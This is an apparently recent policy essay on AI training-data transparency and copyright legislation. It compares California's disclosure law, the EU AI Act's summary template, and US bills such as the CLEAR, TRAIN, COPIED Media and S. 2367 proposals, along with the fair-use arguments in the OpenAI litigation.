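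Other large developers have not been much more specific. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that xAI, the developer of Grok, also listed broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. Sokhansanj (2026), in the legal commentary *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, described OpenAI's and Anthropic's postings as high-level and general, OpenAI's particularly so. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, thought a chatbot had written Anthropic's, partly because of its headings and bullet points. Formatting can't prove that, and a chatbot could write an accurate disclosure.

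California's law has no penalty clause. Sokhansanj expected the state's attorney general to enforce it through a general statute against unfair competition, but as of January the attorney general had not explained how detailed a summary must be. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected other companies to base their postings on OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If they do, postings as vague as those could become the norm.

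xAI sued California's attorney general over the training data law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and the Fifth by taking its trade secrets without compensation. It also says the law is too vague to follow.

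On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law for xAI while the case continues. The extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he treated the summaries as commercial speech, which has weaker constitutional protection, because they help customers choose between models. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no customer could use them. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point once both sides had produced more evidence.

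xAI took his refusal to the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard argument on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, Popular AI reported. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

A win for California would help the CLEAR Act less than one might expect. In the appeal, Attorney General Rob Bonta argued that the summaries "will help consumers decide" whether to use a model, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, backed the state on similar grounds in its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). A federal list of registered novels wouldn't do much for people choosing a chatbot and would mainly help owners protect their rights, so the government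 would have to defend it as a way of enforcing copyright. Bernal did not consider that reason, though it may well be a stronger one.

### What developers have published in Europe

The EU's AI Act is more demanding. It requires any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, a phrase that the CLEAR Act shares. (General-purpose models can do many different tasks, like the ones behind chatbots.) The European Commission wrote a template, and developers must use it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer has to give:

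- the types of content, with the amount of each in broad ranges
- a list of the large public datasets it used, and a description of its private ones
- the names of its crawlers, which are the programs that collect web pages, and the period in which they collected
- a list of the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, or for smaller firms the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is fewer
- whether it trained on its users' data.

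The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that developers must rank the domains by how much content they took from each. The Commission said it had set different levels of detail for different sources to protect trade secrets. The template does not require a list of individual works.

OpenAI filled in the form for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in Europe in September 2026. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) runs to seven pages and contains more information than the California posting. In it, OpenAI named one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and one crawler, GPTBot. It reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. When asked whether it had licensed data from copyright owners, it ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no", and wrote that it enters into "broad partnerships". In the space for domain names, it listed only kinds of website,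 such as "document-hosting and sharing services".

Even the figures are hard to interpret. OpenAI gave its crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018. The company was founded in 2015, so the earlier date may refer to the age of archived pages. The size ranges don't help much either. Maynard, who compares the summaries, pointed out that the top range for text has no upper limit, so it includes both GPT-5.5 and a much smaller open model with three billion parameters.

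OpenAI's answers are fairly typical. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin looks for these summaries and grades them from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). In its August review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab complained that the summaries were very hard to find and that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. Most providers that named Common Crawl didn't say which version they used, although the archive changes with each new collection. The lab also objected to noncommittal wording, such as Anthropic's statement that "some data was collected up to" a certain date.

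More summaries have appeared since. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 of them, along with 46 models that the lab thought should have one but for which it found none. These are some of the grades, which reflect the lab's reading of the law and are not official findings:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
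| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The top grades show that a developer can complete the form properly. But Pleias, a French start-up, trains on public-domain and openly licensed text, so it has little reason to fear what an author might find in its answers. The companies with the most to lose from detailed answers have generally given vaguer ones.

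The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office was investigating compliance, according to the AI Accountability Lab, which cited Euractiv and mentioned no fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers may disclose more once a fine looks likely, so it is too early to conclude that the European rule has failed.

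### Could an author find her book?

Suppose the novelist reads everything OpenAI has published under both laws. She can't learn from the California posting whether her books were used for training, because its sentence about copyright doesn't distinguish her work from any other novelist's.

The European summary gives her one lead. Somebody once posted 40 pages of her second novel on a website, and she can look up whether Common Crawl archived that site. If it did, the pages may have reached OpenAI. She can't be sure, because OpenAI didn't say which version of the archive it used, and it filtered the pages before training. OpenAI also wrote that it uses a US government list of piracy sites as "a signal" when deciding which sites to exclude, but she can't tell from this whether it excluded the one that has her book.

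If OpenAI had instead listed the top 10% of domains, as the template requires, a newspaper publisher might have found its own site there, and a shadow library's address would have been a serious clue for any author. But the novelist still wouldn't know whether the company had copied her book from that library. Her own website would almost certainly have been too small to make the list.

An individual author can therefore learn almost nothing about a particular book from these documents, unless a developer names a dataset that anyone can download and she can search it for her title. The CLEAR Act would go much further than either law because it would require disclosure for each registered work, but Congress would have to make sure the regulations kept that requirement. The European precedent is discouraging because the Commission turned "sufficiently detailed" into a form about datasets and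 domains, and developers then gave less than the form required.

### Burden, unknown ownership and trade secrets

Listing every work would be an enormous job. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, 10 trillion tokens of text come to 10 billion documents, not counting images. Even under California's much lighter rule, Goodwin (2025) named assembling comprehensive dataset documentation as one of the main difficulties. The Knight Institute's argument that California's law doesn't seem to impose an undue burden doesn't automatically apply to the CLEAR Act, because the page of generalities that California accepts takes almost no effort to write.

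The burden depends a good deal on the material. Files in pirated book collections usually carry a title or an author, and a company that scanned its own books knows what it bought. Web pages are harder, but developers already run software over every page to remove duplicates and low-quality text, and could record each page's source at the same time. Recording sources for the next model is much easier than recovering them for one trained four years ago. The Commission lets the developer of an older model explain gaps in its information if it can't fill them, or could do so only with a disproportionate burden. The CLEAR Act has no such exception and would probably be fairer with one.

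Unknown ownership is a bigger problem. A web page seldom shows whether its text is registered, and a photograph may have passed through a dozen sites without its photographer's name. The Copyright Office's catalogue records titles and names, so a developer can't use a picture to look up its registration number. Some developers could help by no longer stripping out the names of authors and owners, but they still couldn't identify every registered photograph among a billion images. The Register might accept a list of web addresses for material that a developer can't identify. Or Congress could limit the duty to books, recordings and films, which often have standard identifying numbers.

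xAI's main objection is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. It argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", and told the appeals court that even an incomplete list of its sources could help competitors work out what to gather for their own models. California replied that xAI had not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. Sokhansanj added that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. That is a good answer to xAI's complaint about a high-level summary, but it is weak evidence about the CLEAR Act because those two companies disclosed so little.

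Competitors could learn some things from a full list of registered works, such as which technical publishers a company had found worth using, but not how the company filtered the text, how heavily it weighted each source or how it trained the model. Sokhansanj noted that another California law, S.B. 53, lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. A similar exception for training data could defeat the purpose of disclosure, since a developer might claim that its whole list was secret. He also thought that xAI's Fifth Amendment claim could be stronger because California's training-data law covers models released before it existed, whose developers could not have known that they would have to disclose anything. The CLEAR Act also covers existing models, so it would face the same argument.

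### How the CLEAR and TRAIN Acts compare

| | CLEAR Act | TRAIN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The developer, before release | The owner, once she suspects a developer |
| Works covered | Registered works only | The requester's own copyrighted works |
| Who bears the cost | The developer, for a full inventory; the Copyright Office, for the rules and database | The owner, for each request; the developer, for each search |
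| Who learns what | Anyone can see which registered works the developer reported | Only the owner learns, in confidence, which of her works the developer used |
| If the developer does not comply | Penalties, an order to stop using the work, legal fees | A presumption that it copied the works, and possible contempt of court |

The CLEAR Act would help many more people than the TRAIN Act. An author who had never heard of a small AI company could find her book in its notice, and a writers' organisation could search for all its members at once. Under the TRAIN Act, the author would have to guess which companies to ask, and ask again for each new model.

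The CLEAR Act would also cost more at the start, because a developer would have to list every registered work it trained on, even if no owner ever looked. Under the TRAIN Act, the cost would depend on how many owners requested subpoenas. Subpoenas would be far cheaper if only a few hundred owners requested them, but if hundreds of thousands did, the developer would need a searchable index anyway, and publishing a list from it would add little cost.

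Evidence from California and Europe suggests that the TRAIN Act is more likely to get a direct answer about a particular book. Developers have given general answers to general questions, but it is harder to answer "Did you use this novel?" with a description of document-hosting services. The owner would also have more to gain from enforcing the TRAIN Act, because its presumption would help her in an infringement suit, whereas under the CLEAR Act she could recover only her legal costs. Under a February 2025 version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412*, by contrast, an owner who did not get the information she was due could sue for $1,000 per violation or her actual losses, whichever was greater, and keep the money.

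Congress could pass both, as Schiff would presumably like. The novelist would search the public database first. If her book was missing and she still believed the company had used it, she could send a subpoena, and the company would have to check its records for that one title.

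## The case for requiring permission, and the bills that would do so

A novelist who learns that a company trained on her book gains little if the company was entitled to do it. Many copyright owners therefore want the law to require permission. Two Senate bills and a discussion draft would do so, but they differ on whose permission a developer would need and for which works.

### Why owners think developers should have to ask

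On 16 July 2025, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley heard the case for requiring permission. The attorney Maxwell Pritt testified that AI companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were "running the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in our nation's history", Giella reported. The novelist David Baldacci said that when he discovered AI could generate storylines like his, he felt as if someone had "stolen" everything he had ever created.

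The complaint is partly about scale. People who rely on fair use have often copied only a little, such as a paragraph quoted in a review. A developer copies millions of whole books and sells access to the model it makes from them. The amount copied and the commercial purpose both count against the developer in a fair use case, though courts have let search engines copy entire books and pictures. But search engines help people find books, and people may have less reason to buy a thriller if a chatbot can write one.

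The leaders of seven conservative groups made this point in a letter printed with the record of the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing *Too Big to Prosecute?* (2025). They wrote that language models can now produce "virtually any creative work that can compete with" human ones, and that AI companies "should simply have to obtain a license". They also cited a poll in which 87% of Trump voters said developers should get permission before training for-profit systems on creative works. The poll came from the Human Artistry Campaign, which advocates for creators, and few people will tell a pollster that companies shouldn't need permission.

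The objection to AI training must concern copying and scale as well as competition. A young novelist who has read all of Baldacci's books also competes with him, but she doesn't copy them to do so, and she can't write a thousand of her own in a few days. People disagree about how much income creators have lost so far.

In a motion of 4 September 2026, the Authors Guild (2026) and other plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had pirated authors' books, trained on them and traded them with each other like currency. The Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief in the same litigation on 29 October and announced it as a request to stop generative AI's "stealing".

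The piracy argument persuades some people who reject the others. Bloomberg Government's commentary *Copyright Law Set to Govern AI Under Trump's Executive Order* argues that training takes no protected expression, but that the fair use defence "evaporates" when the copies are pirated. Not all judges have agreed. The argument also supports a much narrower law than copyright owners want. A developer could satisfy it by buying one second-hand copy of each book, as Anthropic later did, and Baldacci would earn nothing from that sale. None of the three proposals distinguishes pirated books from purchased ones.

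Owners also point out that AI companies pay for everything else they need, such as chips, electricity and engineers. Hundreds of entertainers, including Paul McCartney and Cate Blanchett, signed an open letter to the White House arguing that AI companies should license creative works as other industries do, according to The A.V. Club's *Hundreds of entertainers sign open letter calling for AI copyright protection*.

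Some copyright owners can already set terms. Laughing Place's *Disney and OpenAI* reported that Disney's deal with OpenAI let the video generator Sora use more than 200 Disney characters but barred OpenAI from training on Disney's material. Disney also invested $1 billion in OpenAI. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, said AI companies had already trained on films and series that its members wrote and the studios own, and it urged the studios to defend them.

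The comparison with chips is imperfect because a company can't lawfully take chips without paying, while its right to copy a novel for training is in dispute. Still, the comparison makes it harder to argue that asking a business to pay for books would be odd.

In his written testimony, Edward Lee (2025), a law professor at Santa Clara University, cited a Delaware judge who had let an AI company appeal early on fair use because "these questions are hard". The judge's remark is a reason to doubt Pritt's certainty about the law, but it could also be a reason for Congress to write the rule itself.

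### S. 2367: permission from the person

Suppose a freelance photographer photographs a shopkeeper wading out of his flooded shop. She keeps the copyright and licenses the picture to a newspaper, which puts it on its public website. A company scrapes the picture and trains a commercial image generator on it without asking anyone. Today she could register the picture and sue for infringement, and the company would argue fair use.

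Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), S. 2367, five days after the hearing. It would create a new federal tort (a civil wrong that people can sue over) separate from copyright infringement. A company would be liable if it used an individual's "covered data" without their "express, prior consent". Training a generative model that the company sells or uses would count as use, as would generating content that imitates the person's data.

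Covered data includes any copyrighted material that an individual "generated", registered or not, so the photograph qualifies. It also includes anything that identifies a specific person, so the shopkeeper could probably sue too, although he has no copyright in the picture. The newspaper could not sue, because the bill gives rights only to individuals.

The word "generated" could matter a great deal to people who create works for an employer. The bill doesn't say that a screenwriter must own the copyright in her script to sue, so members of the Writers Guild might gain a claim that the TRAIN Act would not help them pursue. But a court could decide that a script belonging to a studio is no longer the writer's data.

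The photographer would have to agree in advance, by a "clear, affirmative act", to the specific use, and the company would have to prove that she did. Putting the picture on a public website would not count as consent. If the newspaper sold its archive to the company, her consent would be valid only if someone had also named the company to her in a notice separate from the general terms and conditions, and a link to a privacy policy would not be enough. Some licences that developers have already bought from publishers might therefore not cover freelancers' work, and a newspaper that passed on the picture might be liable for aiding the company.

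If she won, she could recover her actual losses, three times the company's profits from using her data, or $1,000, whichever was greatest. The profits from one picture would usually be tiny. If a company made a $1 billion profit from a model trained on a billion images and a court divided it equally among them, her share would be $1, tripled to $3. The $1,000 minimum would therefore usually set the award, and a million successful claimants at that amount would cost the company $1 billion. The court could also award punitive damages and legal fees, and order the company to stop. The company couldn't use an arbitration clause or a class-action waiver agreed before the dispute to keep her out of court.

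S. 2367 does not mention fair use. Chris Mammen, a lawyer at Womble Bond Dickinson, told AdExchanger in *Sorry, LLMs, Congress Might Make It A Whole Lot Harder To Train* that the bill doesn't try to displace earlier rulings or deny that fair use exists. That seems right, but it might not help the company much, because the company could win the copyright case over the photograph and still lose on the bill's separate tort claim.

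### The COPIED Media Act: permission for labelled works

Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced the *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025), S. 1396, in the U.S. Senate with Blackburn and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. Much of the bill concerns deepfakes and labels for AI-made content, but one clause covers training on works that carry "content provenance information", a machine-readable record of a file's origin and history. Nobody could knowingly train an AI system on such a work for a commercial purpose without the owner's "express, informed consent". The developer would also have to follow the owner's terms of use, including any terms about payment.

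If the photographer's camera embedded a provenance record and the newspaper's website kept it, the company would need her permission. If the picture never had one, the bill would not help her. Many cases would be less clear. If her name were in the file's ordinary metadata, for instance, a court would have to decide whether that is the "state-of-the-art" information the bill requires.

The record might also be lost before the work reaches the company. The company would still be liable if it knew, or should have known, that somebody had removed the record unlawfully. A large website would break the law by removing it for almost any reason, but a small one would do so only if it acted knowingly and as part of an unfair or deceptive practice. So if a small local paper accidentally lost the record while shrinking a picture for its website, the company might be free to train on the picture. The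 company might also be free to train on works whose records were stripped by websites before the bill became law.

The word "knowingly" is also hard to apply. A company whose software collected a billion images could say that no employee knew the photographer's image had a record attached. The photographer would answer that software can check for records automatically, but the bill doesn't specify whether ignoring them counts as knowledge.

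She could sue for compensation, an order against the company and her legal expenses. With no minimum award, she might recover only what a licence for one picture would have cost. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could also enforce the law, which may matter more because they could act over thousands of pictures at once.

This bill does not address fair use either. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Senators propose COPIED Act* (2024), a blog post on the previous version, observed that it had no exceptions and seemed to be outside the copyright system. That version preserved copyright owners' rights under other laws but did not specify whether it preserved the limits on those rights. S. 1396 contains the same clause.

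### Blackburn's draft: no fair use for training

Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would amend the fair use section of the Copyright Act. Under Title XV of the 291-page discussion draft, which her office published on 18 March 2026, unauthorised copying or "computational processing" of copyrighted works to train or develop AI "shall not constitute fair use". In her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Blackburn called for "one federal rulebook" to protect creators, among others, and to help America win the race for AI.

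The photographer would bring an ordinary infringement claim, and the company could no longer use fair use, its main defence. The draft doesn't define "unauthorized", so the usual rules on permission would presumably apply. The newspaper could license the picture for training if her contract allowed it. The company might also argue that a website implicitly gave permission by letting the company's crawler in, and developers would have much more reason to argue this without fair use.

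The usual remedies would also apply, including statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. These can reach $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. To qualify for them, the owner generally must have registered the work before the infringement began or soon after publication. A photographer who registered only after discovering the copying would have to claim her actual losses and the company's profits from the picture instead.

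Two other clauses go beyond training. One would make it infringement to generate content that "reproduces or derives from" a copyrighted work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects that every output of a language model derives from its training data in some sense, and that the clause would make nearly every major model illegal. A court might read the clause more narrowly, by analogy with copyright's existing concept of a "derivative work", which normally has to resemble the original. But the draft doesn't require that reading, and it would be unwise to leave such an important question to the courts.

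The other clause covers models made by "inference, distillation, or similar processes". Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The law would treat the new model as containing the copyrighted works used to train the old one unless its developer could prove otherwise by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard.

The draft also incorporates the TRAIN Act and repeats the COPIED Media Act's rule on consent. The photographer could therefore subpoena the company's records first and, if her picture had a provenance record, sue on both grounds. The Authors Guild welcomed the draft, according to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The Copyright Alliance began its own statement that week by welcoming the White House framework, which would leave fair use to the courts. A statutory ban on the fair use defence is therefore not the only outcome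 that copyright owners would accept.

### Which works each proposal covers

The Congressional Research Service describes the three proposals as imposing liability for training on "some or all copyrighted material". Blackburn's Title XV covers all of it. S. 2367 covers works that individuals made, plus a great deal of personal information that nobody can copyright, while the COPIED Media Act covers works with a provenance record. Small changes to the photograph's story produce different results:

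| If... | S. 2367 | COPIED Media Act | Blackburn draft, Title XV |
|---|---|---|---|
| the picture never had a provenance record | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| a staff photographer took it, so the newspaper owns the copyright | The photographer might be able to sue; the newspaper could not | The newspaper could sue | The newspaper could sue |
| nobody registered the copyright | She could sue | She could sue | She would have to register first |
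| a university trained a model on it for its own noncommercial research | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| the copyright had expired | Covered only if the picture identifies someone | Possibly covered, if it had a provenance record | Not covered |

The result in the last row looks like a drafting mistake. The COPIED Media Act protects any "work of authorship" of the kinds listed in the Copyright Act and doesn't require the copyright to still be in force. Read literally, it could let somebody scan *Pride and Prejudice*, attach a provenance record and demand payment from anyone who trained on the scan.

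### Search engines, researchers and small companies

All three texts could affect systems other than generative AI, such as search engines. The COPIED Media Act applies to training any system that uses AI "or an algorithm", a description that fits search engines. Under S. 2367, using data "includes" training a generative model, which suggests that the bill also covers other uses, such as indexing a web page about someone. Title XV defines training to include "embedding", a technique that search engines use to compare the meaning of a query with that of a page.

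Few owners want to disappear from search results, so Congress could exempt software that indexes works to help people find them. The exemption would need to cover links and short extracts but not summaries that replace the article. In their letter, the conservative groups accused Google of using publishers' articles to write AI summaries that reduce visits to the publishers' websites, and of removing publishers from search if they refused. They called this a choice between "a slow or sudden death". An exemption for everything a search company does would leave those publishers with the same choice.

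S. 2367 and Title XV also need an exemption for research. A university that trained a model on medical papers without permission could be liable under both, even if it never sold the model. The U.S. Copyright Office, by contrast, concluded that fair use depends on "what works were used, from what source, for what purpose", as quoted in Mintz's *US Copyright Office Releases Third Report* (2025). Limiting the rule to commercial training, as the COPIED Media Act does, would solve most of this problem. But it would also create a loophole, because a company could pay a university to train a model and then take over the model. Congress could close the loophole by requiring permission once anyone uses the model commercially.

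Small developers have the strongest complaint. If Title XV became law, they would have to show permission for all their copyrighted training material, audit its sources and keep thorough records, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). Under S. 2367, a start-up that fine-tuned a model on stories by 5,000 people could owe at least $5 million.

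Owners can reply that a small restaurant has to pay for its ingredients too. That comparison is fair if a start-up can find and pay thousands of owners in practice, but it doesn't answer the objection to the distillation clause. A start-up that distilled Meta's Llama 3 would have to prove either that Meta used only authorised works or that no expression from unauthorised works survived in the new model. Only Meta has the records to prove what it used, and memorisation is hard to rule out. An exemption for developers who had no reason to suspect a problem would be more reasonable.

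### Free expression

Critics also argue that requiring permission would undermine the purpose of fair use. The tech trade group CCIA (2026) and two allies told a California court in April 2026 that fair use exists to promote progress, "not protectionism". The American Action Forum, a think tank, raised a First Amendment objection in *COPIED Act of 2024*, arguing that the bill restricts speech as well as copying if attaching a provenance record lets an owner block new creations and AI training.

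In 2003 the Supreme Court described fair use as one of copyright's built-in protections for free speech, and indicated that copyright laws need no further First Amendment review if Congress has not altered their "traditional contours". Title XV would remove a category of copying from fair use, and developers would surely argue that this alters those contours. The other two bills might be more vulnerable to this argument because they provide no fair use defence.

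For ordinary works, owners have a decent answer. A developer that has to license a novel can still use its ideas and facts, and a critic can still quote it. Requiring permission may also support speech, because license fees can help fund it. Joel Thayer, who signed the conservative groups' letter, argued in a commentary printed with it that small publications depend on paywalls to fund their reporting, and that AI companies could destroy them by taking their articles for free.

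That answer works less well for S. 2367, because the bill covers information about people as well as how it is expressed. A biography of a senator "relates to" the senator, so a developer might need the senator's consent to train on it, even if the biographer had agreed and been paid. Senators have an interest in what biographers write about them, and a law that let them keep an unflattering biography out of AI models would be hard to defend. Congress could avoid this by confining the bill to private data and copyrighted works.

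### Models that already exist

Developers have already copied billions of works, and none of the three texts clearly applies to that copying. In 1994, the Supreme Court told judges to presume that a new law does not attach new consequences to past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. Title XV would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the other two bills set no starting date for their rules on training. If the company had finished training on the photograph before the law took effect, it would have a good argument that the old rules applied.

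Owners could reply that the fair use provision in Blackburn's draft only confirms what the law already was, since the draft calls it a "clarification". Courts don't have to accept that label, particularly when some judges have already ruled the other way. Under S. 2367, the photographer might argue that selling the old model still "exploits" her picture. All three texts also cover some AI-generated content, so an old model could create new liability each time somebody used it. And a company that kept its training set would have to copy the pictures again to train its next model.

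A law that applied only to future training would still favor the companies that copied early, because they could keep using models built from free material while newcomers had to pay for theirs. The advantage would shrink as the old models became obsolete, unless a company used them to generate training data for new ones. Title XV's distillation clause would make this practice much riskier, which is the best reason to keep some version of the clause.

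## The case for leaving the law as it is

People who think Congress should not restrict training give two reasons. Some say training is already lawful because a model learns facts, patterns of language and style, which nobody owns. Others say the courts should decide whether it is lawful before Congress acts. Neither view requires the other. Someone who thinks training infringes copyright might still want the courts to rule first, and a developer confident that training is lawful might want Congress to say so now. The Trump administration holds both views.

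### What a model takes from a book

OpenAI set out the first view in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September in a suit brought by the Authors Guild and others. The company's lawyers wrote that it used books "to distill broad statistical patterns about human language", along with general concepts and facts. They argued that this purpose could hardly be more different from that of the authors, who wrote their books for people to read and enjoy. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a page on OpenAI's website, says more briefly that fair use is about "facts and knowledge belonging to everyone".

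Copyright protects only the way an author expresses something. Anybody may read a history of the Civil War and retell all its facts in new words. But an AI developer can't get at the facts without first copying the words. Judges have faced this problem in cases about search engines, plagiarism checkers and companies that copied software to learn how it worked. Matthew Sag, a law professor who has written about these cases since 2009, calls the common principle "non-expressive use". If copying is only an intermediate step, and the public does not ordinarily receive the author's expression, the copying is usually fair use.

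As evidence of its purpose, OpenAI points to how it grades its models. It sets aside some text that it never trains on, then measures how well the model predicts the next word in that text. A model that had merely stored its training data would do well on familiar passages and badly on new ones. OpenAI compared the scores on training text and unseen text to a student's marks on a practice exam and the real one, and said it relies mainly on the score for unseen text. This is decent evidence that the company wants a model that can handle new text, but it doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model that handles new text well can still have memorised some of its training data.

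The figures in the brief suggest that ChatGPT does reproduce text from the plaintiffs' books, though seldom in ordinary use. OpenAI's expert found such text in 14 of a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or 0.00007%. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation a week, about 700 of those conversations would contain text from the books at the same rate, typically a few dozen words. The plaintiffs' expert bypassed ChatGPT and prompted the underlying models more than 5.3 million times. He got text from the books in 0.53% of attempts, or about 28,000. The longest passage was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6% of the novel, and OpenAI pointed out that it also appears in Amazon's free sample.

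Nobody would read a novel this way, but the claim that models learn only what copyright doesn't protect is a little too strong, at least for very popular books.

The newspapers suing OpenAI allege that it built one of its datasets from web pages that people had already picked out as good. In *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it*, Jason Kint (2026), who runs the publishers' trade group Digital Content Next, writes that this alone might defeat the company's main argument, since OpenAI was seeking out the quality that publishers pay for. That goes too far, because a carefully edited article is also a better source of facts and grammar, and a student who learns from good writers owes them nothing for it. But the allegation, if true, makes it harder to say that any one publisher's work is a trivial part of a very large dataset.

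The EFF is less concerned with OpenAI than with everyone else who relies on fair use. McSherry and Noble wrote for the group in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* (2026) that the dispute affects billions of people who have no part in the lawsuits, including researchers, journalists and people with disabilities. The article appeared on 30 October, the same day the EFF filed a brief in the OpenAI litigation. Mike Masnick had made a similar point in Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026), warning that a ruling against training would damage search engines, book scanning and research that mines large collections of text.

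The EFF argued in 2025 that owners can also use copyright to keep rivals out. The legal research service Westlaw refused a start-up a licence and then sued it, and the lawsuit put the start-up out of business. Getty Images sued over the training of Stable Diffusion and soon after introduced its own image generator.

The worry about harming search engines and research applies more to a sweeping court ruling than to a carefully written statute, because Congress can exempt both by name. So far, the drafters of the bills that would require permission for AI training haven't been that careful.

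### Letting the judges go first

The second view is the White House's formal advice to Congress. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the administration said it believes training is lawful but asked Congress to avoid "any actions that would impact the judiciary's resolution" of the question. It suggested that Congress could let copyright owners bargain collectively, provided the law did not address when, or whether, a developer needs a licence. It also asked Congress to keep watching the courts and to consider later whether creators need more protection. It did not mention a later law to protect developers if they lose in court.

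Blackburn's draft would plainly go against this advice, as would any bill from developers' allies in Congress that declared all training lawful. S. 2367 would bypass the courts' answer less directly, by creating a separate claim.

The TRAIN and CLEAR Acts are easier to reconcile with the framework because they would leave the fair use test alone. It would be strange to read the framework as a request that Congress keep evidence from judges, even though "impact" is a broad word and training records might well affect who wins a lawsuit. A member of Congress could support both the White House's position and either disclosure bill.

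Letting judges rule first has several advantages. The figures on how often ChatGPT repeats books came from a lawsuit in which each side had its own expert and could challenge the other's methods. A judge can treat a pirated thriller differently from a purchased medical journal, while Congress would have to write a rule that covers both. An appeals court can also correct a bad ruling more easily than Congress can repeal a bad law.

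Judges can only interpret existing law, though. They can't create a licensing body or exempt small companies from a rule that applies to large ones. Even if the Supreme Court held that all training was fair use, Congress could still decide that developers should pay. The courts-first view is therefore a reasonable position on how to read the current Copyright Act, but it leaves open what the Act should say.

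### What the Justice Department told the court

On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest with Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is handling the combined copyright suits against OpenAI. A federal statute lets the department do this in any lawsuit that involves the country's interests, without becoming a party or asking permission, though the judge may ignore the statement. The filing appeared to be the government's first in the cases over AI training, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026).

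The department began with national security, calling AI "critical for U.S. national security capabilities" (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*) and warning that burdens on American developers would help foreign adversaries. In a social media post, Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general and one of the lawyers on the filing, blamed that danger on "a plainly incorrect understanding of copyright law" (Waldvogel, 2026, *DOJ urges judge to rule for OpenAI, Microsoft in N.Y. Times lawsuit*). Masnick, who agreed with the department's legal analysis, thought the national security argument "pretty weak" and unnecessary. Sag, another supporter, would be surprised to see a judge give it as a reason, though he suspects it might influence a ruling without being mentioned.

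The government also has a narrower way to protect defence work. Federal law already lets it authorise a contractor to use a copyrighted work. The owner can then claim compensation from the government but can't stop the contractor. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) notes that the Justice Department did not contend that it had authorised any of the copying in these cases. If a military model depended on copyrighted novels, the government could use that power without a general rule for every chatbot.

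The department also argued that requiring licences could reduce competition, a point Techdirt considered decisive. If developers had to buy licences, the department said, perhaps only the largest companies could afford to train models, and the fees would serve mainly as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". Small publishers would suffer because they own less to license and would have fewer AI tools to help them compete.

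*U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports, however, that the department took "no position" in a footnote on whether a licensing system would be financially or logistically feasible. A judge who is asked to fear an oligopoly might reasonably want a cost estimate, even though one can believe that fees would hurt small companies without knowing what a whole system would cost. The oligopoly argument is also an odd one to make on behalf of OpenAI, which would presumably be among the companies able to pay.

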